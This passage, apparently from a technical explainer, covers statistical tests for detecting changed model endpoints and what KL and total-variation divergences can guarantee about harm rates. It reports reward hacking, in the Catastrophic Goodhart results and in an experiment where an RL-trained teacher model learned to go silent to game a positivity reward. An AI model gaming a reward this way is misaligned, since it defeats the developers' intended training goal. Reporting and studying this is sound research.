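3. Split the pool into two groups of four and compute the difference again.
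4. Repeat for every possible split, or for a large random selection of them.
5. Find the share of splits whose difference is at least as large as the original one. This share is the p-value.

There are 70 ways to choose four replies from eight. Only the original split and its mirror image give a difference of 6, so the p-value is 2/70, or 0.029. At the usual 5% threshold, the company would conclude that the models' replies differ in length. With only three replies from each model, there would be 20 splits, and the p-value could not fall below 0.10 however different the models were.

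The test assumes that the labels are interchangeable if the models are the same. If the old model answered mostly easy prompts and the new model mostly hard ones, the difference in prompts alone could produce a small p-value. Both models should therefore answer the same prompts, and the test should shuffle the labels separately within each prompt.

### Three tests for changed endpoints

Gao and colleagues based Model Equality Testing on MMD with a simple string kernel. The kernel counts the positions at which two replies to the same prompt have the same token, which makes it a version of the Hamming distance. With an average of 10 replies to each of 25 prompts, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantized and watermarked models, meaning it detected the change in about that share of trials. A kernel that recognised only identical replies did worse because identical replies are rare.

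The string kernel compares only how often each token appears at each position, so it can miss changes in which tokens occur together. Suppose an old model says "don't wait" half the time and "please call" the other half, while the new model says "don't call" and "please wait", each half the time. If each word is a token, every word has the same frequency at each position in both models, so the MMD is zero even though the advice has reversed.

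In the commercial audit, Gao and colleagues accepted an endpoint if its replies matched either the full-precision weights or a half-precision version, and they required a p-value below 0.01. They repeated each test on ten samples and failed an endpoint if at least half rejected the match. Each audit cost less than $1. Prompts about coding and general instructions exposed more failures than the Wikipedia prompts did. Some of the differences were as large as those between unrelated models: Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. (One of the researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI, an audited company whose endpoints passed. The paper discloses this and says that no provider knew of the work before publication.)

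Log-probability tracking, the method of Chauvin and colleagues, needs much less text. The tester sends the letter "x" several times, each time requesting one token of output and the log-probabilities of the most likely candidates. The method averages each candidate's log-probability over the requests in each period, calculates the average absolute difference between the two periods, and applies a permutation test. On 290 deliberately altered versions of five open models, it scored 0.915 and Model Equality Testing scored 0.670, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation of changed from unchanged models. But only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many providers, returned log-probabilities.

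*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a single-token test that needs only text. It uses border inputs, prompts where two or more tokens are almost tied as the most probable. At temperature zero, small variations in the calculation determine which token is chosen, so repeated requests produce different answers. A tiny change to the model can break the tie, so that the same token is returned every time. To find border inputs, the tester sends many short prompts three times each and keeps those that produce more than one answer. The test then compares the answers with an earlier sample, using total variation averaged over five prompts.

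| | Model Equality Testing | Log-probability tracking | Border inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Text | Log-probabilities | Text |
| Requests per check | 250 | 10 | 15 |
| Longest output in tokens | 50 | 1 | 1 |
| Approximate cost of 1,000 checks at GPT-4.1 prices | $160 | $0.16 | $0.25 |
| Findings on commercial endpoints | 11 of 31 differed from Meta's weights | 37 suspected changes on 29 of 189 | 8 of 53 changed |

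The evidence that the flagged changes were real is uneven. Chauvin and colleagues contacted four providers about suspected changes, but two didn't reply and two wouldn't share details. Together AI's public changelog supports one of the border-input study's eight cases. It recorded that the company had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different model.

The measured size of a shift also depends on the prompts, as border inputs show. The researchers chose these inputs because they are extremely sensitive, so a total variation of 0.5 on one of them may accompany a negligible change on ordinary questions. The result is useful for detecting a change, but a safety report shouldn't give it as the size of the shift.

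In *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) sample replies to a fixed set of prompts, add up a distance across the prompts, and accumulate evidence from permutation tests over time.

### Measuring the noise floor

Measured divergence is usually above zero even when the model hasn't changed, partly because of sampling. If the company in the three-reply example draws two samples of 100 replies each from the old model, the total variation between them will average about 0.06, which is larger than the true shift of 0.04 caused by the harmful update. With 10,000 replies in each sample, the average falls to about 0.006.

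The rest of the noise comes from how the model is run. *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of running the same model, one of which reused stored intermediate results. The KL divergence was about 8 × 10⁻¹¹ at 32-bit precision, and 0.00002 and 0.001 in the 16-bit formats FP16 and BF16, respectively. A divergence of 0.0001 would therefore be above the noise at 32-bit precision and in FP16, but well below it in BF16.

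To measure the noise floor, the company should run the old model twice, using the same prompts, settings and number of replies that it will use for the new model. It should then compute the same divergence between the two runs and repeat the process many times to get a range of values for an unchanged model. If the old-to-new divergence is larger than 95% of those values, chance alone is unlikely to explain it. Gao and colleagues used this approach in their main simulations, drawing both samples from the reference model 1,000 times. In a separate check at the 5% level, their test raised false alarms for unchanged models in 4% to 7% of trials, close to the expected 5%.

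The repeated runs need to cover normal operating conditions. Two runs a minute apart on the same quiet server will give a noise floor that is too low, and a routine move to other hardware may then look like a new model. In the laboratory, Chauvin and colleagues imitated a busy server by mixing their test prompts with unrelated traffic. On live endpoints, they flagged a change only when their statistic rose at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint and passed a fixed minimum.

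A noise floor can also be too high. If the runs include a server with a fault like Anthropic's 2025 misconfiguration, the company will treat the fault as noise. It has to decide which conditions are normal before it measures, and someone should read the unusual replies.

### Why significance is not importance

A p-value depends on the number of samples as well as the size of the shift. Suppose an update raises the share of replies that open with a greeting from 50% to 50.1%. For n replies from each model, the standard error of the difference is approximately

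√(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / n).

With 1,000 replies from each model, the standard error of the difference is 2.2 percentage points, so the test has almost no chance of detecting a change of 0.1 points. With ten million, which is ten days of the chatbot's traffic, the standard error is 0.022 points. A measured difference of 0.1 points would then be about 4.5 standard errors, with a p-value below 0.00001, though the greeting matters no more than it did with the smaller sample. The standard error keeps shrinking as n grows, so any difference the test can measure will eventually become significant.

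The string kernel was poor at distinguishing half-precision weights from full-precision weights, but other tests that Gao and colleagues tried distinguished them every time with enough samples. The researchers still treated both versions as legitimate in their audit. A strict test with a large sample would have failed endpoints for using a format that the researchers considered acceptable.

A non-significant result can be just as misleading. Suppose the company tests 50 emergency prompts on each model and finds one harmful output from the old model and three from the new one. These are the expected counts if the harm rate has tripled from 2% to 6%, yet a permutation test gives a p-value of 0.62. The company would need roughly 400 emergency prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting that increase at the 5% level.

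The power of a general test also varies between models. With 250 replies from each version, Model Equality Testing always detected 8-bit quantization of Llama-3 70B but flagged the 8-bit version of Llama-3.1 8B in only 8% of trials, hardly more often than it flagged an unchanged model. If the smaller model had passed the test, that would have been almost no evidence that its weights were unchanged.

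A useful report gives the estimated divergence with an interval, the noise floor, the number of samples, and the smallest shift that the test would probably have detected. Whether a shift of that size could be harmful depends on what the divergence can guarantee about harm. Showing that harm has stayed within the tolerance requires a test designed for that purpose.

### Errors that distort the result

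A common mistake is to compare averages from different text. Suppose the divergence between two models is 0.001 nats per token on ordinary prompts and 0.05 on prompts about emergencies. If replies are equally long, the average is about 0.00105 on the chatbot's normal traffic, where one conversation in 1,000 involves an emergency, and 0.0059 on a test set where 10% do. Someone who compared last year's average on normal traffic with this year's on the test set could report a nearly sixfold increase even though neither model had changed. Kishino and colleagues found that different random subsets of one large collection gave very similar estimates, but they didn't examine the effect of changing the subject matter.

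A related error is to have each model score only its own replies. Suppose one model produces reply A or B with equal probability, and another produces C or D with equal probability. Each gives its own replies an average log-probability of −0.69, so the averages match even though the models never produce the same reply. KL divergence requires both models to score the same replies.

Cutting the distribution down to its most probable items can remove the harmful output from the measurement altogether. If a tester keeps only the top two replies in the three-reply example and rescales them to add up to 1, KL(P ‖ Q) for the harmful update falls from 0.019 to 0.00036, because the advice to wait is no longer counted. A better method is to keep the items that appear in both models' lists and put all the remaining probability in an "everything else" category. The result may still understate the divergence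 between the full distributions, but it can't overstate it. Chauvin and colleagues instead give each missing token the lowest log-probability in that response's list, which is the highest value it could have had.

Software can also miscalculate KL divergence. Yang and colleagues tested the KL functions in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. They compressed a language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, to 8 bits by two methods that left its outputs almost unchanged. When they ran the models in FP16, the standard function gave average KL divergences that were 19.0% too low for one version and 4.4% too low for the other. It also gave negative values for 30.2% and 12.3% of tokens, although an exact KL divergence cannot be negative. In one setting, the computed average was exactly zero.

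The error arises because KL divergence shrinks with the square of the difference between the models' probabilities. If two models' token probabilities differ by about 1% in relative terms, the KL divergence is about 0.00005. Rounding a number to FP16 can introduce a relative error of 0.0005, ten times the divergence. The function subtracts nearly equal rounded numbers, so the result may be mostly rounding error. The standard advice is to replace negative values with zero, but this only hides the negative results and doesn't correct the positive values that are also wrong.

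Repairing the function alone wasn't enough, because its inputs had already lost the necessary detail. The solution was to calculate the divergence directly from the logits, the raw scores that the model produces before the software converts them into probabilities. This matched a high-precision reference for every token. The company can run a quick check of its own by comparing a model's saved outputs with an exact copy of them, which should give zero. It should also look for negative values at individual tokens. (An estimate based on sampled replies can fall below zero by chance, so a negative value there doesn't necessarily mean that the code is faulty.)

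## What the size of a divergence can guarantee about harm

A measured divergence limits how much the harm rate can have changed, even for harms that nobody thought to score. A safety check based on this limit could avoid using a judge to score outputs, and so avoid the judge's errors. But the limit is usually too loose to be useful for rare harms, and it doesn't apply if the company measured the divergence on prompts that don't represent the model's actual use.

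### The basic limit

Write H for the set of harmful replies, so that P(H) is the old model's harm rate and Q(H) is the new model's. H is one of the sets of replies over which total variation takes the largest difference, so

|Q(H) − P(H)| ≤ TV(P, Q).

This limit holds however the company defines harm. Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, give a more general version, in which total variation is the largest possible change in the average of any score between 0 and 1. The limit therefore also covers a judge that returns a probability of harm. If the score runs from 0 to 10, for example because it is weighted by severity, its average can change by at most ten times the total variation.

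KL divergence is usually easier to estimate for long replies, and Pinsker's inequality turns it into a limit on total variation:

TV(P, Q) ≤ √(KL / 2).

Pinsker's inequality holds for KL in either direction. If the divergence is 0.01 nats per reply, total variation is at most √0.005, or about 0.071, so the harm rate can't have changed by more than about 7 percentage points. For the invented health chatbot, a 7-point increase across all conversations would add about 70,000 harmful outputs a day to the current 20.

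### A sharper limit for rare harms

Pinsker's inequality takes no account of how rare the harm was to begin with. A better limit comes from the data-processing inequality, which Foster and Rakhlin summarise as the rule that discarding part of an observation cannot increase the divergence. Suppose the company discards everything about each reply except whether it is harmful. Two outcomes remain, with harm rates p for the old model and q for the new one, and

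q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln[(1 − q)/(1 − p)] ≤ KL(Q ‖ P).

The largest q that satisfies this is the highest harm rate the new model could have. The same reasoning applies to KL(P ‖ Q), with p and q swapped on the left side.

| Invented health chatbot, all conversations, KL of 0.01 nats per reply | Highest possible harm rate per 100,000 | Multiple of the old rate |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 2 | 1 |
| Two-outcome limit, KL from new to old | about 260 | about 130 |
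| Two-outcome limit, KL from old to new | about 1,000 | about 500 |
| Pinsker's inequality | about 7,100 | about 3,500 |

KL from new to old gives the tighter limit because it counts a wrong reply that has become common at its new, higher frequency.

Even the tightest limit in the table allows 2,600 harmful outputs a day, which is more than the 1,000 conversations a day that describe emergencies. Suppose the old model gave wrong advice in 2% of emergencies, and the new model did so in all of them but otherwise matched the old model exactly. If the wrong replies kept their relative frequencies, KL(Q ‖ P) would be ln(1/0.02), or 3.9 nats, on emergency prompts and zero on the rest. The average over all conversations would be 0.0039 nats, so a company that approved every update below 0.01 nats would approve this one.

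The company does better if it measures the divergence on emergency prompts alone, where the old harm rate is 2% and the tolerance allows 3%. Setting p to 0.02 and q to 0.03 in the two-outcome formula gives 0.0022, so a KL(Q ‖ P) below 0.0022 nats per reply would guarantee that the new model is within the tolerance.

For a reply of 300 tokens, that is about 0.000007 nats per token. Yang and colleagues measured noise of about 0.001 nats in BF16. If noise of that size occurred at every token, it would be more than 100 times too large to give the guarantee, even for an update that does nothing.

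At 0.01 nats per token, a 300-token reply has a divergence of 3 nats, and Pinsker's inequality limits the change in any probability to √1.5, or about 1.22. No probability can change by more than 1, so this limit rules nothing out. The same is true at any divergence of 2 nats or more, which this model would reach after 200 tokens. The two-outcome limit still restricts the change, but it allows a harm rate of 2 in 100,000 to rise to about 34%.

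None of this means that a divergence of 3 nats is dangerous, only that the company can't use it to rule harm out.

### The guarantee covers only the prompts that were measured

The limits above apply when the two models are compared on one mix of prompts, with the same system prompt and settings. Training can easily break this condition. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned VibeThinker-3B, a small open reasoning model, to refuse harmful requests. During training, a system prompt told the model to refuse such requests. They removed it for the final tests because people who download an open model may not use one.

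One of the training methods penalised KL divergence from the starting model. The software calculated that penalty with the guardrail in place, and the recorded values were small. Latif and colleagues derive the Pinsker limit on the unsafe rate, averaged over prompts, but point out that the recorded values don't limit the change in ordinary chat. If the guardrail made both models refuse everything in identical words, their divergence with the guardrail would be zero, but they could still behave completely differently without it.

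The software generated replies at a temperature of 0.7 and dropped the least likely tokens, but it took the probabilities from the model without those adjustments. The average of the recorded values was therefore not an unbiased estimate of the KL divergence between the two models.

Testing the model without the guardrail showed that this method left the unsafe rate on 200 harmful prompts almost unchanged, at 15.2% compared with 15.4% before. The small KL values could not have shown that the rate had barely changed.

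A model can change so much unnoticed because, for small updates, KL divergence depends on the direction in which the weights move as well as the distance. Some directions barely affect replies to the measured prompts, so the weights can move a long way in those directions with almost no increase in KL. Limiting the distance itself would avoid this problem. Latif and colleagues show that such a limit would also restrict the change in the unsafe rate, but only if someone knew how fast that rate can change as the weights move. They didn't estimate this.

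### Small divergences and very large losses

Total variation can limit a harm rate because the rate can't exceed 1. The average amount of harm has no such maximum if a single reply can cause an enormous loss. This is a serious problem when the harm is heavy-tailed, meaning that its extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential curve. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that for any heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean, another distribution can have an arbitrarily small KL divergence from it and an arbitrarily large mean.

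The proof works by moving a little probability far into the tail. Consider a hypothetical trading assistant whose loss on a task exceeds x dollars with probability 1/x², for any x of at least 1. Its average loss is $2. An update raises the chance of losing more than $1 million from one in a trillion to one in 100,000, but leaves the relative probabilities of losses above that threshold unchanged, and likewise below it. The average loss rises to about $22, while the KL divergence from new to old is only 0.00015 nats.

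A more extreme update could instead raise the chance of losing more than $1 billion from 1 in 10¹⁸ to 1 in 100 million. The average loss would again be about $22, but the divergence would be only about 0.0000002 nats. Raising the loss threshold further while keeping the average loss the same can make the divergence arbitrarily small, because the extra probability needed shrinks faster than the divergence per unit of added probability grows.

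"Catastrophic Goodhart", by Kwa and colleagues, is about reward rather than losses. Developers often train a model to get a high score from a reward model and use a KL penalty to stop it drifting into replies that exploit the reward model's errors. If those errors are heavy-tailed, a model can get an arbitrarily high score with almost no KL penalty and be no more useful than before. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

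If the tails are light, meaning that extreme values are rare enough, a limit on KL does limit the average, and the change in the average shrinks to zero as KL does. Kwa and colleagues sampled scores from two open reward models and found them mostly consistent with light tails, though one plot for random text was ambiguous. They also searched for text with unusually high scores, and found that using the best result in 1% of replies would have increased KL by more than 13 nats while raising the average score by less than 0.03.

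Real-world losses may be harder to bound than reward scores. A model with a limited reply length has finitely many possible replies, so the largest average loss from any one of them must be finite, but it can be too large for the total variation limit to be useful. That limit is the largest loss times the total variation. If the largest loss is $1 billion, a total variation of 0.00001 still allows the average loss to rise by $10,000 per task.

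The theorem shows only that such distributions exist. An ordinary update is unlikely to produce one by accident, but training that rewards risky behaviour could push a model towards one. For harms with extreme outcomes, the company needs a limit on how much the probability of any single reply can increase.

### Capping the probability ratio

Suppose that no reply is more than c times as likely under the new model as under the old one. Adding up the harmful replies gives

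Q(H) ≤ c × P(H).

A cap of c limits the new harm rate to c times the old rate, so it stays useful when harm is rare. With a cap of 2, a rate of 2 in 100,000 can rise to at most 4 in 100,000. The cap also limits the average loss to c times its old value, even when rare losses are extremely large. The invented trading assistant has no such protection, because its update made the largest losses 10 million times as likely.

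Some systems satisfy a cap by design. Suppose the chatbot's owner starts using the old model to generate four replies to each prompt, and shows the user the one that a reward model ranks highest. A given harmful reply can appear only if it was among the four, so its probability can at most quadruple. This limit holds for every prompt, including untested ones, however the reward model ranks replies.

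Quantilizers, which Taylor investigated in 2016, apply the same idea to systems that pursue a goal. An ordinary optimiser picks the action with the highest score. A quantilizer ranks the actions a trusted system might take by score, then samples from the best 10%, say, in proportion to the trusted system's probabilities. No action can therefore be more than ten times as likely as it was under the trusted system. Sampling from a smaller top fraction gives better scores but weakens this guarantee.

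Near access-freeness, which Vyas, Kakade and Barak proposed in 2023, limits copying of a copyrighted work by capping how much a model's reply probabilities can exceed those of a comparison model that never saw the work in training. If the real model is at most c times as likely as the comparison model to give any particular reply, then it is also at most c times as likely to produce something close to the work, which the comparison model could do only by coincidence.

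One way to build such a model is to split the training data in two and train a model on each half. If the data contain no duplicates, at least one of the two models never saw the work. The combined model gives each reply the lower of the two models' probabilities and rescales the results so they add up to 1. The cap is 1/(1 − TV), where TV is the total variation distance between the two models. This is 2 when TV is 0.5, but 1,000 when TV is 0.999, which is quite possible for long replies.

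A cap is much harder to verify by measurement than to build in. No sample can show that every ratio is below c, because a reply that never appeared in the sample could have any ratio. The company can get a weaker result if it has both sets of weights. It samples replies from the new model and calculates the ratio for each. If none of 3,000 replies exceeds the cap, then with 95% confidence such replies make up less than 0.1% of the new model's output, and

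Q(H) ≤ c × P(H) + 0.001.

On emergency prompts, capping the ratio at 1.4 would limit the new harm rate to 1.4 × 2% + 0.1%, or 2.9%, which is just inside the tolerance. This cap is hard to meet for long replies. Even if each token's probability rises by no more than 1%, the probability of a 300-token reply can rise by a factor of 1.01³⁰⁰, or about 20. Keeping that factor below 1.4 would require a limit of about 0.1% per token.

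### Measures built from the harm itself

Total variation has to allow for every possible definition of harm. An integral probability metric considers only a chosen family F of scoring functions and takes the largest change in any of their averages:

IPM(P, Q) = max over f in F of |E_P f − E_Q f|,

where E_P f is the average score of the old model's replies. If the family contains the company's harm score, the metric limits the change in the harm rate. Taking every score between 0 and 1 gives total variation. Wasserstein distance corresponds to all the scores that never differ between two replies by more than the distance between those replies. The square root of MMD, as defined earlier, corresponds to a family that depends on the kernel.

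A smaller family can give a much tighter limit, as the three-reply example from the previous section shows. In that example, the harmful update moved 0.04 of probability to the advice to wait, and the harmless update moved the same amount to the other emergency reply.

| Largest rise in wrong advice that each measure allows, in percentage points | Harmful update | Harmless update |
|---|---|---|
| True rise | 4 | 0 |
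| Total variation | 4 | 4 |
| Pinsker's inequality, KL from new to old | 11.6 | 4.4 |
| Two-outcome limit, KL from new to old | 4.0 | 1.4 |
| Wasserstein distance | 4 | 0.4 |
| MMD | 5.7 | 1.8 |

Only Wasserstein distance gives a limit tight enough to show that the harmless update stays within a tolerance of 1 point. It does so only because the invented distances suit this harm. The limit would be loose for a harm they didn't suit.

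The effort needed for estimation varies a great deal. For a short list of scores, the company only has to average each one. By a standard calculation for scores between 0 and 1, checking 20 scores takes only about 1.7 times as many replies as checking one with the same precision and confidence, and checking 1,000 takes only about 2.6 times as many. But each score needs a judge, and judges introduce problems of their own.

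Estimating the Wasserstein distance between texts can take a very large number of replies. If software represents each reply as a list of ten numbers, halving the estimation error can take about 1,000 times as many replies in the worst case, and real representations usually have hundreds of numbers. Halving the error in MMD takes about four times as many replies, however long the list. MMD is therefore more practical, but its limit on the change in harm applies only to harm scores that suit the kernel, and someone would have to show that they do for real text.

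H-divergence starts from a decision instead. Dirmeier, Albert and Perez-Cruz (2023), in *Simulation-based Inference for High-dimensional Data using Surjective Sequential Neural Likelihood Estimation*, describe the measure, which Zhao and colleagues introduced. Someone lists the available actions and the loss from each. H(P) is the lowest average loss that any single action can achieve when replies come from P. One version of the divergence is

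H(½P + ½Q) − ½[H(P) + H(Q)],

the extra loss from having to choose one action for a mixture of the two models rather than the best action for each.

Suppose the chatbot's owner can pay a nurse to check every emergency reply. Each check adds a loss of 0.04 units and prevents all harm, while each unchecked harmful reply adds a loss of 1 unit. Under the old model, not checking is better, with an average loss of 0.02. Under the harmful update, the average loss would be 0.06 without checking, so checking is better, with a loss of 0.04. Under the mixture, the average loss is 0.04 with or without checking. The average of the lowest losses under the two models is 0.03, so the divergence is 0.04 − 0.03, or 0.01.

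If the nurse's check cost 0.10, not checking would be the best choice for both models, so the divergence would be zero even though the harm rate had tripled. This version is therefore useful for telling whether the shift should change the decision, but it doesn't put an upper bound on the harm.

When a decision has only two possible actions, estimating H-divergence takes about as much computation as a few averages. When there is no specific decision, researchers usually fit a statistical model to each set of samples and use its prediction error as the loss. Dirmeier and colleagues used that approach to compare sets of parameter estimates in scientific simulations, which are much simpler than conversations. They also report that Zhao and colleagues found H-divergence detected differences more often than MMD did in several experiments.

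### Divergence limits as a restraint on training

The company discussed so far measures divergence after an update. Developers also limit KL divergence during reinforcement learning, to keep the model close to a base model that learned to imitate human writing. They hope that a model that stays close to an imitation of people won't do things people would almost never do. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, argue that developers can't rely on this for sufficiently capable systems.

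Part of the problem is that KL divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality. Suppose people never take a certain action, but the base model imitates them imperfectly and takes it with probability 0.001. A trained model that copied the base model exactly would have zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from people, because it would sometimes take an action that people never take.

The main argument concerns situations that are new to the base model. Cohen and colleagues consider an ideal imitator that weighs every computer program that could have produced the human behaviour seen so far, and gives shorter programs more weight. If one of these programs is given an extra instruction to maximise reward once some unprecedented event occurs, its predictions before the event stay the same. No amount of data from before the event can therefore count against the altered program, which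 gets less weight than the original only because it is longer.

If the instruction takes 20 bits, for example, the altered program keeps about a millionth of the original's weight. Once the event occurs, a trained model can follow the instruction with a total divergence of at most about 20 bits, or 14 nats, no matter how long it acts or what people would have done. More training data helps only by making simple unprecedented events scarcer, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extremely slowly.

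An experiment with Mixtral, an open language model, tested for a similar effect. One copy, trained by reinforcement learning, played a teacher, and the base model played a student. The teacher received a higher reward when the student's replies sounded more positive. With total KL divergence from the base model limited to 20 nats per conversation, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing too, and the reward model gave each empty reply a middling score of 0.5. Most of the divergence occurred at the start, because once a conversation had gone silent, the base model also predicted more silence.

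With 10 nats, the teacher did this only some of the time. A budget of 10 nats roughly allows behaviour that the base model would show in 1 of 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even 1 in 22,000 real teachers would keep ignoring a student, so they suspect that the trained model was further from human behaviour than from the base model. When another language model compared transcripts, it rated the base model above the 20-nat teacher 89% of the time.

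When conversations were longer but the total KL budget was the same, the share of empty replies stayed about the same for the 10-nat teacher and rose for the 20-nat teacher, even though the divergence per token was lower. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should limit total KL rather than KL per token.

The experiment was small, with three runs at 20 nats and four at 10, one of which the researchers discarded because the model had learned too little. The theorem also describes an ideal imitator that no computer could run. Still, the experiment shows a model exploiting a simple behaviour to which its base model gave some probability. As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator. It gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible account of the humans would give it, and asks for help with the remaining probability. A KL limit relative to that imitator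 would, with high probability, be at least as strict as one relative to the humans, but nobody yet knows how to build such an imitator for a language model.

Cohen and colleagues still prefer KL divergence to total variation as a limit on training. They prove that under a total variation limit, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximise the reward, even if the base model is perfectly trustworthy. When the reward is flawed, those may be the actions to avoid. KL divergence from the trained model to the base model penalises an action more the rarer it was under the base model, and any finite limit rules out actions the base model would never take.

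Suppose the base model takes a disastrous action once in a trillion times. Under a KL limit of 0.01 nats, the trained model could take that action up to about 0.05% of the time. Pinsker's inequality converts this KL limit into a total variation limit of about 0.07, which alone would allow the action up to about 7% of the time.

Total variation is still at least as good a measure for checking a finished update. Once both models are fixed, it directly limits the change in the harm rate, and a limit derived from KL divergence through Pinsker's inequality is never tighter. During training, the worst model that the limit permits matters far more, because the optimiser searches among all the permitted models.

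## What experiments show about divergence and consequences

The limits in the previous section cover the worst possible update. Most updates are far from that case, so a divergence too large to guarantee anything may still predict the consequences fairly well. Researchers have tested this most thoroughly on compression, because they can compress one model in dozens of ways and run every copy on the same text.

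### Answers that flip while accuracy stays the same

Much of this work goes back to *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024), which compared open models with quantized copies of themselves. (Xu and colleagues had measured something similar in 2021 in BERT, an older language model.) Across six quantization methods and seven benchmarks, accuracy changed by no more than about 2%. Five of the six methods still flipped many answers, up to 13.6%, from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The two kinds of flip roughly cancelled out in the average.

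The gains and losses in right answers cancelled out because compression acts like noise in the model's probabilities. Noise changes an answer most easily when the top two options are close, and a model tends to be less certain when it is wrong. In one 4-bit copy of Llama 2 70B, 5.0% of the right answers changed, compared with 13.2% of the wrong ones. Some of the wrong answers became right, which made up for the right answers lost.

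When a harm is rare, the changes may not balance in this way. Suppose the invented chatbot answers 1,000 emergency prompts, 980 acceptably and 20 harmfully, and compression flips 1% of the acceptable replies and 20% of the harmful ones. About 10 acceptable replies become harmful and 4 harmful ones become acceptable, so the harm rate rises from 2% to about 2.6%. The harmful replies were twenty times as likely to flip, but there were too few of them to offset the newly harmful ones.

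Dutta and colleagues also found that ranking the compressed models by KL divergence gave almost the same order as ranking them by flips on MMLU, a set of exam questions (rank correlation 0.981). When GPT-4 graded the models on 80 two-part conversations, compressed models with many flips did significantly worse than the originals.

### Converting a divergence into changed tokens

*How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026), a single-author preprint, measures the link more precisely. It compares 19 open models with 802 altered copies of them. The nine kinds of alteration included quantization, pruning, removing layers and adding random noise to the weights. Felicio had each copy and its original predict every next token of the same text, and counted how often their most probable tokens differed.

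The share of changed tokens was close to the average total variation, with a median ratio of 1.05 and a ratio between 0.89 and 1.29 for 95% of the copies. An average total variation of 0.04 per token therefore means that roughly 4% of the top tokens change. This match isn't mathematically required. Total variation sets an upper limit on the number of changed tokens, but a typical copy reached only 16% of that limit. Felicio suggests that compression moves a model's raw scores much as random noise would, which gives a ratio near 1.

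KL divergence is harder to convert into a share of changed tokens. If compression shifts the raw scores by a small amount ε, the gap between the two leading tokens moves in proportion to ε, while KL grows in proportion to ε². The share of changed tokens therefore rises with the square root of KL. But reports usually average KL over all tokens before the root is taken, which hides how KL is spread across them. Suppose every token in one text has a KL of 0.01 nats, while in a second text a tenth of the tokens have 0.1 nats and the rest have none. Both texts average 0.01 nats, but the average square root is 0.1 for the first and 0.032 for the second, so the second should have about a third as many changed tokens.

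Maths problems resemble the second text, because most of their tokens are nearly certain and a few carry most of the divergence. Across models and types of text, the number of changed tokens that went with a given square root of KL varied fourfold. Felicio checked how often this would mislead someone comparing two copies whose shares of changed tokens differed by at least 10%:

| Pairs in which the copy with more changed tokens had the smaller divergence | KL divergence | Total variation |
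|---|---|---|
| Same model, same text | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Same model, different types of text | 8.1% | 0.7% |
| Different models and types of text | 10.8% | 1.3% |

Felicio registered some predictions in advance and tested them on new material. On computer code, the ratio to total variation stayed between 0.98 and 1.05 for all eight models. On three further models, it stayed in the expected range for 37 of 38 copies made with real compression software. In other tests on code, however, it fell to about 0.91 for one of these three models. Felicio did not test fine-tuning.

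For some uses, a changed token is itself a problem. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts tokens and a large model accepts or rejects them, so every rejected token wastes time. Total variation predicted the share of accepted tokens with an average error of 1.1% to 2.4% when the large model always chose its top token. For the health chatbot, changed tokens matter if they alter the advice.

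### Volume and direction

Similar amounts of change can have very different effects on accuracy, as Felicio found with two pruned copies of Gemma 3 4B. On maths problems, both copies had a KL divergence of 0.10 nats and nearly the same share of changed tokens. The copy made with magnitude pruning, which deletes the smallest weights, lost 33.3 percentage points of accuracy. The copy made with Wanda, which also considers the size of the signals each weight receives, gained 4.8 points.

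*Displacement Is Not Direction* (2026) separates the two quantities involved. The volume is the number of prompts on which one model passes and the other fails. The direction, f, is the share of those prompts on which the compressed model is the one that passes. Over N prompts,

new score = old score + volume × (2f − 1) / N.

The formula is true by definition for any pass-or-fail test. When f is one half, the score does not depend on the volume.

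Suppose two updates to the invented chatbot each change the verdict on 40 of 1,000 emergency prompts. The first turns 40 acceptable replies into harmful ones, so f is 0 and the harm rate rises from 2% to 6%. The second repairs all 20 harmful replies and makes 20 acceptable ones harmful, so f is one half and the harm rate stays at 2%, though different people now get the bad advice. A divergence might help estimate how many verdicts changed, but it can't distinguish the first update from the second.

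### A threshold that held for accuracy

If a divergence is small enough, it may change too few outputs for the direction of the changes to matter. In *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models*, Helcig, Kurtić and Alistarh (2026) added increasing amounts of random noise to the weights of six models, as a stand-in for quantization. They tested the models on reasoning, knowledge, maths, code and retrieving information from long texts. All six models kept their original accuracy while KL stayed below 0.01 nats per token. Above that level, maths and code were more sensitive than retrieval, and larger models tolerated more. This is useful reassurance because the theoretical limits rule out almost nothing for a 300-token reply at 0.01 nats per token.

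The threshold is less useful for separating good copies from bad ones. Helcig and colleagues also tested models that other researchers had compressed to 4 bits with the QTIP method. Llama 3.1 8B had a KL of 0.017 and kept 97.9% of its accuracy, but Llama 3.3 70B had a larger KL of 0.024 and kept 99.9%.

They therefore calibrate each model separately. For small divergences, the share of accuracy kept is roughly

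1 − α × KL,

where α depends on the model. Suppose a 4-bit copy has a KL of 0.05 and keeps 98% of the original accuracy. Then α is 0.02 / 0.05, or 0.4, and a copy should keep at least 99% if its KL is below 0.01 / 0.4, or 0.025. After choosing a copy this way, they measure its actual KL and start again from a different calibration point if the prediction was badly wrong.

None of these benchmarks measured safety. Scores varied by around 1% between runs of the same unchanged model, and a rise in wrong emergency advice from 2% to 3% would be hard to detect with a test that noisy. *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* describes errors in PyTorch's KL function, so a threshold this low also needs careful arithmetic.

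### Fine-tuning that weakens safety

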